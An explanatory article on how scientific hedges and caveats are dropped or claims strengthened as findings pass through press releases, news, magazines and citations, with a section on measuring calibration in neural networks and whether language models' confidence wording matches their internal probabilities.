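# How hedges are lost when science is popularized, and what language models learn from the result

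## Hedges, claim strength and calibration

Scientists usually qualify their results. They write that a drug "may" help or that data "suggest" a cause, and they list what their study could not settle. Most people learn of the results from a press release, news story, blog or summary (together, downstream text), often written by someone other than the scientists. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to write from huge collections of text that include both research papers and downstream text. To trace what happens to the qualifications, researchers need a way to tell how certain a sentence sounds and whether that certainty is justified.

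### One finding, several wordings

Suppose researchers follow a large group of people for some years and find more cancer among those who drink wine. A writer can report that "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", that it "might increase cancer risk", or that it "increases cancer risk". All three describe the same data, but only with the last does the writer claim that wine causes the increase. A study in which people choose for themselves whether to drink cannot easily establish this, because illness might lead people to drink more, or another habit common among wine drinkers might cause the cancer.

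Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) ranked such wordings on a seven-level scale in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. The quoted examples are theirs.

| Level | Kind of statement | Wine and cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | nothing about a relation between the two |
| 2 | No relation | an outright denial that the two are related |
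| 3 | Correlational | "is associated with increased cancer rates" |
| 4 | Ambiguous | "linked to cancer risk" |
| 5 | Conditional causal | "might increase cancer risk" |
| 6 | Can cause | "can increase cancer risk" |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | "increases cancer risk" |

Claim strength is the strength of the relation a sentence asserts, as ranked on this scale. Researchers in this field say that a press release or news story exaggerates when it makes a stronger claim than the paper it reports. The paper is only a baseline. Sumner and colleagues did not assume that papers are right, and suspected that many already overstate their results. So a news story can be true even if it exaggerates the paper, and false even if it doesn't.

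The levels are ordered by what the words logically mean, but people do not always read them that way. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the study on newer material, cites later evidence that readers do not consistently distinguish the "might", "linked" and "associated" levels. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to imply that X causes Y, but inferred from the plainer "X is associated with Y" that Y causes X. Moving from level 3 to level 5 therefore changes what the writer has asserted, but may have little effect on what the reader concludes.

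### Hedges, boosters, attribution and caveats

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". George Lakoff brought the term into linguistics in the early 1970s for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", as in the statement that whales are "more or less" mammals. Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, traces how later linguists extended the term from fuzzy categories to cautious claims without agreeing on a definition. Some of them call the same words "downtoners", "mitigation" or "stance markers". Two studies that count hedges may therefore be counting different things.

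Boosters, the opposite of hedges, are words such as "clearly", "definitely" and "proves" that strengthen a writer's commitment to a claim and leave readers less room to disagree. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, the linguist Ken Hyland reports finding 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words in 240 research articles from eight disciplines.

Attribution assigns a claim to a source ("the researchers say wine increases cancer risk") and so shifts responsibility for it. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, classify such phrases as able to make a claim sound either more or less certain. The effect depends on the source. "Two recent studies demonstrate that" adds weight to a claim, while "they said" adds hardly any.

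A caveat is an explicit statement of a study's limits. Sumner and colleagues quote one about a population study of soft drinks: "It cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". Hedges are usually part of the claim, often in the verb, whereas caveats tend to have their own sentences, so an editor short of space can delete a caveat without rewording the claim.

### Why scientists hedge

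The obvious reason to hedge is accuracy. If the evidence shows only that X may cause Y, then "X may cause Y" is correct and "X causes Y" is a mistake. Hyland (2005) finds two further motives mixed in with this one in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, which draws on interviews with academics and on their articles.

Academics hedge for two reasons, self-protection and courtesy. They build reputations by making the strongest claims their evidence supports, but they lose standing when a claim proves wrong. Phrases such as "it seems that" or "the model implies" let them make a claim without fully committing to it. Hedging is also courteous because the readers of a research article are the peers who will decide whether to accept its claims. A flat assertion treats them as if they had nothing to contribute, whereas "we suggest that" presents the claim as one position for them to judge.

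Hyland warns that it is often impossible to tell which motive lies behind a particular hedge. A journalist who drops a merely polite "we suggest" removes no information about the evidence, but one who drops an accurate "may" changes the finding. Complaints about lost hedges are harder to judge because the two deletions can look the same on the page.

How often a field hedges doesn't show how uncertain its findings are. In a set of 56 articles, Hyland counted 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing, 18.5 in philosophy, 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hyland attributes the difference largely to readership, since physicists mostly write for specialists who already share their assumptions and need less persuading, while writers in the softer fields can take less for granted. Philosophers hedged about twice as often as physicists per 1,000 words, but almost four times as often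 per paper because their papers were longer.

### Three ways of measuring certainty

The easiest method is to count words from a list. For the 240 articles, Hyland searched for 320 words and phrases that mark a writer's stance or address the reader. He then examined every hit in context, and a colleague independently checked a sample. This checking is necessary because a word such as "might" can also mean strength, but studies of very large collections of text have to skip most of the checking.

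Coding by hand is slower but closer to the meaning. Sumner and colleagues compared the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story with the abstract and discussion of the paper, reasoning that news puts its main claim first. If a text made several statements about the same relation, they scored the strongest one. Coding each paper with its press release and news stories took three to four hours. Two people coded roughly a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time (a kappa of 0.88, where kappa corrects for chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Bratton and colleagues later had two people code everything. A caveat halfway down a story does not lower its score, so Sumner and colleagues searched the full text for caveats separately.

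The third method starts from readers' impressions. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain a finding sounded on a six-point scale, then adjusted SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to predict the ratings. On findings held back for testing, its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is accurate enough to compare hundreds of thousands of sentences, but not to judge a single one. The annotators' own agreement score was 0.67, so part of the error comes from inconsistency in the ratings.

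These methods can give different answers about the same sentence. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". It casts strong doubt on the causal claim but contains no word from their list of hedges, so a program that counts hedges would class it as confident. Across their annotated findings, those with more hedges tended to be rated less certain, but the correlation was only 0.55 in magnitude. Even that may overstate how well the word list measures certainty, since they chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge. When they trained a simple statistical model on only the frequency of each hedge word, its predictions on the test findings had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.02).

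A sentence can also gain a hedge while making a stronger claim. If a journalist changes "is associated with" to "might increase", a program that counts hedges will rate the sentence as more cautious. But the claim rises two levels on the seven-point scale, so by that measure the journalist has exaggerated it.

### Calibration

How certain a sentence sounds is one matter, and whether the certainty is deserved is another. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of being right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. In the standard statement for neural networks, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, perfect calibration means that

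$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

Nobody can check this directly, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

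$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each of the $M$ groups $B_m$, the gap is the absolute difference between the share of right answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf). The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of all $n$ answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine answers from a model that labels pictures as cat, dog or toad. With five groups of equal width, the lowest two are empty and the rest look like this:

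| Group | Confidence of each answer | Share right | Average confidence | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 2/9 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 4/9 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 3/9 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to about 0.10, so confidence and accuracy differ by about ten percentage points on average. Most of that comes from the top group, where the model was overconfident. In the middle group it was slightly underconfident. The formula adds both kinds of error together, so a high ECE alone does not show that a model is overconfident; the gaps must also be mostly in that direction.

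The figure also depends on the grouping. Sorting the same nine answers into ten groups instead of five (with 0.70 counted in the 0.6–0.7 group) raises the error to about 0.18. A useless model can also score well. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0, even though it cannot tell cats from anything else.

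In real systems too, a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small early network with a 110-layer one on the same set of images. The larger network classified more of them correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

### Evidence, probability and wording

An image classifier has only one kind of confidence to check, but when a language model writes a sentence about science, three different things can be taken for the sentence's certainty.

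The strength of the evidence is a property of the research and doesn't depend on any language model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors grade it explicitly. The *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) bases confidence in a finding on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on the degree of agreement.

Researchers can also look at the probability the model assigns to the claim. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of the option it picked. For free-form answers, they usually ask the same question several times and check how much the answers agree.

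Most users see only the wording of a model's answer. *Linguistic calibration* is the match between the certainty this wording conveys and how often the answer is right. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020) gives the example of a chatbot that might confidently pick the feathers when asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier. In a well-calibrated model, answers that open with "Obviously" are right more often than answers that open with "I'm not sure, but", and by as much as the words imply.

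The strength of the evidence for a claim, the probability a model gives it and the wording the model uses can fail to match. If the claim about wine rested on a single small survey that hundreds of websites had repeated, the evidence would be weak, but a model trained on those websites could still give the claim a high probability. The model could also write "may" just because sentences about health so often contain it, and its wording would then suit the evidence by luck. Calibration tests would not catch this, since they need questions with known answers, and an unsettled scientific question has none yet.

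In current language models, expressed confidence is only loosely linked to internal probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, the answer-by-answer correlation between the rating and the model's internal probability averaged 0.135. Agreement between the two does not guarantee correct answers either. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they tracked each other fairly well, but the models got many of the answers wrong.

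People mostly judge certainty from words, so Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely". They call a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence "faithful calibration", whether or not the answer is right. They allowed for a model using "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it did so consistently. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase, estimating confidence from how rarely the model's other attempts at the question contradicted the sentence. The averages differed little between phrases, so the choice of phrase revealed little, and each phrase's average changed from one set of questions to another. Most models did rank their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability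 came from counting "no hedge at all" as one of the phrases. For one model, Qwen3-32B, leaving it out lowered the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions from 0.88 to 0.27, so the model's choice of hedge was a much weaker guide to its confidence than whether it hedged at all.

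## How popular accounts rewrite a scientist's sentence

A journalist can drop only the hedges that a paper contains. Varttala counted hedges in 30 research articles from the 1990s, ten each from economics, medicine and technology, and found 22 to 31 per 1,000 words. In all three fields, the discussion section, where authors interpret their results, had the most hedges. Hyland's average for eight disciplines was much lower, at 14.5 per 1,000 words, probably because Varttala used a broader definition that included many rounded or vague quantities.

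| Hedges per 1,000 words | Economics | Medicine | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 26.0 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| Introduction | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |
| Methods | 23.4 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| Results | 31.9 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| Discussion | 36.1 | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Whole article | 30.7 | 22.1 | 21.9 |

(The technology figures for separate sections come from seven of the ten articles, because the other three had no standard structure.)

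A journalist looking for a paper's conclusion will often find it in the discussion, the most hedged part. Abstracts are quicker to read, but in medicine they had 42% fewer hedges than the discussions. Abstracts also cover methods and results, which need less hedging, so this difference may not mean that authors state their conclusions more boldly there.

Hedging rates from different studies are hard to compare, even within one field. In an earlier study of medical papers, which Varttala reviews, Salager-Meyer found that hedges made up about 3.3% of the words in results sections, more than twice Varttala's rate. Salager-Meyer counted emotionally charged intensifiers as hedges, and Varttala doubts that they are.

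Comparisons over time are safer if the list of words stays the same. Yao and colleagues searched more than 2,600 research articles published in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021 for about 50 terms such as "could" and "appear to". Use of these terms fell from 11.6 to 6.7 per 1,000 words, according to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. A word count is not evidence of why authors hedge less. The blogger blames politics, while Yao and colleagues suggest that authors may be promoting their work.

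Hedges have become rarer in other collections too. In *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing*, Bas describes a study that found a decline between 1950 and 2021 in nearly 21 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed. *Epistemic stance and the construction of knowledge in science writing* reports a decline between 1972 and 2017 in 328 articles on how bacteria move in response to chemicals. Within one field, we would expect some decline as researchers settle their early questions. That explanation works less well for *Science*, which covers many fields and mostly publishes new findings.

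The decline also shifts the baseline for measuring exaggeration. If scientists now write "increases" where they would once have written "may increase", a journalist who copies the sentence is not counted as exaggerating.

### How claims harden inside science

A claim can also lose its qualifications as other scientists cite it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them. Because each citation can lead to others, these formed 220,553 paths a reader could follow to find support for the claim.

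Much of the support for the claim added no evidence. Authors tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened it. Papers with no data on the question repeated the claim and cited other papers for it, which Greenberg calls amplification. In some cases, authors cited a hypothesis as though it were an established fact.

Researchers have found similar networks elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews the evidence for an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* describes much larger networks, with 764 documents for a claim about food and 2,926 for a claim about water. The researchers looked for citation paths that ended at a document that either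 gave no source for the claim or did not make it.

Case studies like these cannot show how common the problem is, since researchers are likely to pick claims they already have reason to doubt. In a broader sample of 3,347 citing claims from leading psychology journals, Cobb and colleagues found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work entirely (reported in Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025, *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*).

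Chen and colleagues compared about 13 million pairs of sentences, each matching an author's report of someone else's finding with the most similar result or conclusion in the cited paper. A language model trained on annotated scientific claims scored each pair from 1 (different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Most pairs scored around 3.5. Scores were lower when authors cited both the original paper and a later paper that had cited the original, and lowest when that later paper had described the original badly. Chen and colleagues call this a "telephone effect", after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The pattern suggests that some authors take their account of a paper from someone else's summary.

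However, the score does not measure certainty. One of their examples of a faithful citation, which scored 4.1, cites a finding that playing music and talking to a fetus "is associated with a broad reduction in autistic-like behaviors". The citing authors wrote that it "might prevent" autistic traits. This is a rise from level 3 to level 5 on the seven-level scale of claim strength, so the average score could be high even if citations made the original claims a good deal stronger.

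A claim can also become broader instead of more certain when later accounts omit its original setting, and counting hedge words would not detect this. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter on opioid use among hospital inpatients, and later authors cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions are safe. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and according to research reviewed by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the citing publications acknowledged the hospital setting.

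### Sentence by sentence

Unlike scientists, most magazine readers cannot look up the original paper and object when a writer hardens its claim. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compares research papers with popular articles on the same work, sentence by sentence. Most of the pairs come from *Science* and a popular magazine whose name changed every year, from *Science79* to *Science85*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science published both, so the popular versions did not come from an outlet indifferent to science.

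The simplest change is to delete the hedge. In 1982 a biologist described a tropical bee that feeds on dead animals. According to the paper, the bees "appear to hydrolyze" the flesh (break it down chemically) with a secretion from their glands. Bees tagged in the morning kept returning to the carcass all day, "suggesting" that they passed the food to other workers in the nest. The magazine version drops both hedges, so the inferences read like observations. In it, the bees coat the flesh "with an enzyme that breaks it down", then fly home and regurgitate it to their fellow workers.

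A writer can also strengthen a claim by adding a word. The biologist had reported that this species had lost the structures bees use to carry pollen. The magazine writer called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen". The biologist had just discovered one such bee and could not rule out others. The magazine writer also wrote that the bees eat "any animal", a much broader diet than the biologist had observed.

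A popular account can make a finding look rarer, without saying anything false, by leaving out similar cases. Geneticists who found that cheetahs vary remarkably little in their blood proteins wrote that the species was "unusual but not the only mammalian species" of this kind. They listed the northern elephant seal, the moose, the polar bear and the Yellowstone elk, because a result is easier to believe if others have found something like it. A magazine writer who wanted readers to marvel left out these animals and compared cheetahs with "specially bred laboratory mice".

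Fahnestock also objects to the magazine writer changing "155 soluble proteins" to "more than 150 proteins", and reads the phrase as an attempt to impress. Other readers might take "more than" as a hedge. When Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, asked two people to mark uncertain sentences, the two disagreed about whether "more than threefold" expressed uncertainty.

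The change is harder to see in the cancer example because the popular writer kept many hedges. Researchers cut up DNA from a patient with bladder cancer, sorted the fragments by size, and found the same two bands in healthy tissue as in the tumor. They concluded that an alteration in one gene "appears to be" inherited, and called it "tempting to speculate that there is an association" between the mutation and the cancer. They added that they did not know how often the mutation occurred in bladder tumors. The magazine left out the bands and the cutting sites and instead described "a mutant gene that may have caused his malignancy".

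Fahnestock describes this as replacing signs with effects. The researchers stayed close to what they had measured, while the magazine writer went straight to what it might mean. The writer used "may" and said the researchers "believe" they have found the gene, but turned a speculation about an association into a possible cause and dropped a caveat. The writer therefore exaggerated the claim, even though a count of the hedges would suggest caution.

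Sometimes the stronger claim comes from the scientist. In an article on hibernating bears, the lead researcher said that bears turn urea, a waste product, into protein and in effect digest it. That claim does not appear in the research paper. The article also raised the hope of substances that might one day help people with kidney disease. Fahnestock suspects that the magazine writer asked for a practical use, and wonders whether the researchers could have defended such claims before their peers. Comparing only the paper and the article would make it look as if the magazine writer had invented the claims.

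The most consequential example concerns mathematics. In 1980 the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported that a search for mathematically gifted children had turned up far more boys than girls. Their conclusion began "We favor the hypothesis that" and attributed the difference to "superior male mathematical ability". They thought this ability probably reflected both internal and external influences, and acknowledged that "our data are consistent with numerous alternative hypotheses". *Newsweek* printed their conclusion as a direct quotation but left out the opening "We favor the hypothesis that", so the hypothesis read as a finding.

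*Time* went further and reported that, according to Benbow and Stanley, males "inherently" have more mathematical ability, although the two psychologists had also allowed for external influences. *Newsweek* used results from the eighth-graders tested in 1976, whom Benbow and Stanley had deliberately left out of their most extreme comparison because there were only 22 of them. The magazine reported that more than half the boys in that group had scored above 600 out of 800, and that none of the girls had.

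The paper was a little less cautious than its hedges suggest, though. Right after offering male superiority as a hypothesis, Benbow and Stanley wrote of "This male superiority" as if they had established it. A reader could find support for *Newsweek*'s version in that wording. Benbow and Stanley later complained that press coverage had "confused the issues, rather than alerting people to the magnitude of the sex difference".

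### Five types of statement

To describe such changes more systematically, Fahnestock borrowed a scale from *Laboratory Life* (1979), by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. The scale sorts statements by how firmly a writer presents them as fact. The examples are Fahnestock's.

| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge that insiders take for granted and spell out only for outsiders | a definition of "virus" or "DNA" |
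| 4 | Uncontroversial fact, stated outright as in a textbook | a certain family of viruses is "extremely small" |
| 3 | A claim with a light qualification, such as a reference to its source | "It was recently reported" |
| 2 | A claim whose wording draws attention to the state of the evidence | "This result suggests that" |
| 1 | Open speculation | "it is tempting to speculate that" |

Fahnestock classifies the passage on how the bees digest flesh as type 2 in the paper and type 4 in the magazine. Readers of the paper could tell from the word "suggesting" that the claim was an inference from the movements of tagged bees, while readers of the magazine got the kind of statement they would expect in a biology textbook.

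Latour and Woolgar place a claim with a reference at type 3 because the reference, though usually added to strengthen the claim, also shows that it still needs support. Nobody cites a source for the statement that blood circulates. The hardening that Greenberg found among scientists fits the same scale. An author who cites "X may cause Y" as "X causes Y" moves the claim from type 2 to type 3, and it reaches type 4 once somebody leaves out the reference.

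Statement type and claim strength are separate scales. "X is associated with Y" can be a type 4 statement if the association is beyond dispute. "X may cause Y" is type 2, but it ranks two levels higher in claim strength. In the cancer example, the popular writer moved from type 1 to type 2 and from an association to a possible cause, so the claim rose on both scales but was still visibly tentative.

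Fahnestock says that popular science consists mostly of types 4 and 5, with some type 1 speculation about what a discovery might lead to. If so, it lacks the middle of the scale, where scientists do most of their arguing. Among Fahnestock's own examples, the cancer article is an exception, and so are the reports on mathematics, at least partly. *Newsweek* introduced its shortened quotation as "The authors' conclusion", and *The New York Times* began with "Two psychologists said yesterday". Those attributions would put the claims at type 3, even though the hedges were gone.

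### From proving to celebrating

One reason writers delete qualifications is that, as Fahnestock grants, a short magazine notice has no room for all of them. Another is that scientists hedge partly to protect themselves against expert critics, whom a magazine writer has less reason to fear. But neither reason explains why writers add "only", or why they keep the details that make an animal seem remarkable and cut those that make it seem ordinary.

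Fahnestock's main explanation is a change of purpose. Aristotle distinguished courtroom speeches, which establish what happened, from ceremonial ones, which praise or blame. A research paper is closer to the courtroom speech. Researchers must persuade skeptical peers that they really observed what they report, but they can often leave its importance unstated because those peers will see it. Popular readers may not, so they need a reason to care. Fahnestock finds that writers offer them either wonder (nature or the scientists have done something amazing) or application (the discovery will be useful). Both appeals work better with a certain fact than with a doubtful one, so a writer celebrating bees that digest flesh has a reason to drop the word "appear."

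This fits the bees and the cheetahs better than the reports on girls and mathematics, which were hardly celebrations. To explain those reports, Fahnestock turns to stasis theory, an ancient method for working out what is in dispute in a court case. In the version used here, people first ask whether something happened, then what caused it, whether it is good or bad, and what to do about it. Benbow and Stanley's title asked the first question: was the sex difference a "Fact or Artifact?" *Time* affirmed the difference in the first sentence of its article and asked for the reason in the second. It closed by suggesting that girls should accept the difference and get help to go on from there.

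Meanwhile, scientists were still arguing about the first question. Within weeks, critics in *Science* objected that the children's test might measure what they had learned rather than their ability. According to Fahnestock, the popular press did not report these objections.

Fahnestock thinks that even if a writer translated the paper with as little distortion as possible, readers would move on to causes and remedies by themselves. Gershman and Ullman later found that people infer causes from some statements of association, which is consistent with this view. If Fahnestock is right, restoring a deleted "may" would correct the text but might not stop readers from drawing the same conclusion.

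### What the counts show

The pairs are persuasive partly because Fahnestock chose them. Fahnestock calls the material "selected data" and the study preliminary, and does not report how many sentences the popular writers left unchanged, so the pairs show what popular writers sometimes do but not how often. Fahnestock also warns that Latour and Woolgar's scale may lend the analysis a "specious rigor", because certainty depends on context as well as wording. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick hedged their remark about how DNA might copy itself, but their colleagues saw at once that it was a momentous claim.

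Fahnestock's general conclusion is still testable. If a wider audience inevitably makes writers drop their hedges, popular articles should contain fewer hedges than research papers. Varttala compared research articles with 30 articles from *Scientific American*, ten in each field. The two sets totaled 299,769 words.

| Hedges per 1,000 words | Economics: papers | Economics: magazine | Medicine: papers | Medicine: magazine | Technology: papers | Technology: magazine |
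|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May", "might", "could" and similar | 5.18 | 4.37 | 3.42 | 6.65 | 1.95 | 4.08 |
| Other verbs, such as "suggest" | 7.46 | 4.06 | 4.99 | 4.70 | 3.90 | 3.06 |
| Adverbs | 4.72 | 5.96 | 2.61 | 8.47 | 5.57 | 7.16 |
| Miscellaneous, mostly vague quantities | 2.43 | 7.32 | 5.32 | 12.06 | 4.30 | 11.74 |
| All hedges, including smaller categories | 30.65 | 28.06 | 22.05 | 38.46 | 21.85 | 30.90 |

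In economics, the magazine articles had slightly fewer hedges than the papers, but they had 41% more in technology and 74% more in medicine. So writers don't always hedge less for a wider audience.

However, these totals overstate the magazine's caution, because many of its hedges were rounded or vague quantities. Writing "about 6,000" instead of an exact figure leaves out detail but doesn't warn the reader that a finding may be wrong. In technology, the miscellaneous category, which consists mostly of such expressions, accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase. In economics, the kinds of hedges that usually accompany quantities made up about 49% of the total in the magazine but only 22.5% in the papers. Without them, the rate in economics falls from roughly 24 per 1,000 words in the papers to 14 in the magazine, a drop of about 40%, which fits Fahnestock's expectation rather well.

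It does not hold for medicine, where "may", "might" and similar verbs nearly doubled. According to Varttala, authors who write about diseases and treatments are careful about causes, cures and predictions because they do not want to cause alarm or raise false hopes. Some also know that colleagues will read the article. In Fahnestock's account, the need to interest the public makes writers bolder, but it made these authors more careful.

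Verbs such as "suggest" became rarer in all three fields, though only slightly in medicine. These verbs often tie a claim to evidence, as in "the experiment suggests", whereas "may" can be used without mentioning any. A popular text can therefore contain more hedges than a paper while giving readers less idea of where the uncertainty comes from.

Varttala's comparison has two weaknesses as a test of Fahnestock's claim. First, the *Scientific American* authors were specialists writing at length about their own fields, not staff writers condensing somebody else's paper. Editors did revise the articles, and one author mentioned changes meant to make them more appealing. Second, Varttala gave up on matching each article with a paper on the same subject because the papers were so much narrower. The counts therefore measure how often specialists hedge when they write for the public, not whether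 any particular hedge survived.

Other counts are smaller and disagree with one another. Nemickienė, in *Hedging as a Multifunctional Phenomenon of Research\Popular Research Articles*, examined 20 medical articles totaling nearly 90,000 words, with the popular ones again from *Scientific American*, and concluded that popular articles are hedged less. That contradicts Varttala on the same field and magazine. With so few articles, either the choice of articles or the definition of a hedge could explain the difference. Nemickienė also finds that researchers hedge mainly to protect themselves, while popular writers hedge to hold readers' attention and spare their feelings.

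Choi and colleagues studied newspapers instead of magazines. They sampled sentences from abstracts on genetically modified food and from American newspaper articles on the same subject, and two people labeled the sentences without knowing their source. Where both agreed, 20% of the 75 sentences from abstracts were uncertain, against 28% of the 78 from newspapers. The difference, about seven sentences, is not statistically significant. Their definition of uncertainty also counted vague attributions such as "some people claim", which scientists would regard as evasion, not caution. They had hoped to repeat the comparison on all 648 abstracts and 928 newspaper articles, but their program for detecting hedges was unreliable on this material.

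*Hedging in Popular Scientific Articles on Medicine* (2013) is closer to Fahnestock's design. It examined five research papers on prenatal vitamins and the online articles based on them. Hedges made up 1 to 2.2% of the words in the online articles, which is about what linguists find in research papers. The writers also clearly attributed the claims to the researchers. Several of Fahnestock's examples keep this kind of attribution too, including those from which the writers had removed every "may". Attribution gives readers a reason to treat a claim as somebody's opinion, but it does not tell them how sure that person was.

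Fahnestock's examples and the later counts are compatible, because a writer can state the main finding more firmly and hedge everything around it. The bear article, for example, makes a bold statement about urea and a tentative one about kidney patients. Several other changes in Fahnestock's examples, such as adding "only" or leaving out the moose and the polar bear, do not remove a hedge. To find out how often popular writers strengthen a claim, researchers have to follow the same finding from one text to the next. The first large study to do so suggests that journalists tend to temper claims, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2022).

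## What press releases do to the strength of a claim

A press release, a short account of the research that a university or journal sends to journalists, usually comes between a paper and a news story about it. Journalists rely heavily on these releases. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found that only about 7% of British and Dutch health news stories contained an expert quotation that was not already in the release. If a release overstates the paper's claim, a journalist who copies it faithfully will overstate the claim too, and anyone who compares only the paper with the story may blame the journalist.

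### Exaggeration in 462 press releases

To find out where exaggeration enters, Sumner and colleagues compared papers with their press releases and news coverage. They started with 462 press releases that the UK's 20 leading research universities issued in 2011 about published studies relevant to human health. For each release, they found the paper and any national press coverage, 668 stories in all. They then checked for exaggerated advice, exaggerated causal claims and unsupported inferences from animals to humans.

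They sorted advice into four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to somebody other than the reader (such as a recommendation that doctors adopt a screening test), and explicit advice to the reader or the public. "Children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water" is at the top level. A release counted as exaggerated if its strongest advice was at a higher level than the paper's.

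For causal claims, they used the seven-level scale of claim strength and included only observational studies, in which researchers measure people's habits and health without changing anything. For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, they asked whether the main statements were about humans. Some statements were about humans only by implication. For example, "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby" names no species, but most readers will think of women.

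| | Advice | Causal claims | Animals to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases examined | 213 | 182 | 105 |
| Releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories examined | 360 | 261 | 115 |
| News stories that exaggerated | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| News exaggeration after an exaggerated release | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News exaggeration after any other release | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Odds ratio | 6.5 | 20 | 56 |

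The odds ratio compares the odds that a story exaggerated after each kind of release. After a release with an exaggerated causal claim, those odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. After any other release they were 18 to 82, or about 0.2, so the odds ratio is roughly 20. The ratio for animal research is much less certain because it comes from only 115 stories. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 15 to 211.

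These figures also show roughly how much exaggeration journalists added themselves. Of the 261 stories about observational studies, 92 followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed one that was not exaggerated. The two rates imply about 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and the other three in ten went beyond both the release and the paper.

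Sumner and colleagues warn against simply shifting the blame from journalists to press officers. Scientists usually help draft university press releases and approve them before publication, and in a preliminary survey a surprising number admitted that their releases were exaggerated. The scientist in Fahnestock's example, who told a magazine that bears in effect digest their urea, was probably not unusual.

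Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration attracts more coverage, which is the obvious motive for it. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the data don't rule out an advantage as large as 22 percentage points. Universities also didn't get noticeably more coverage if they exaggerated more often.

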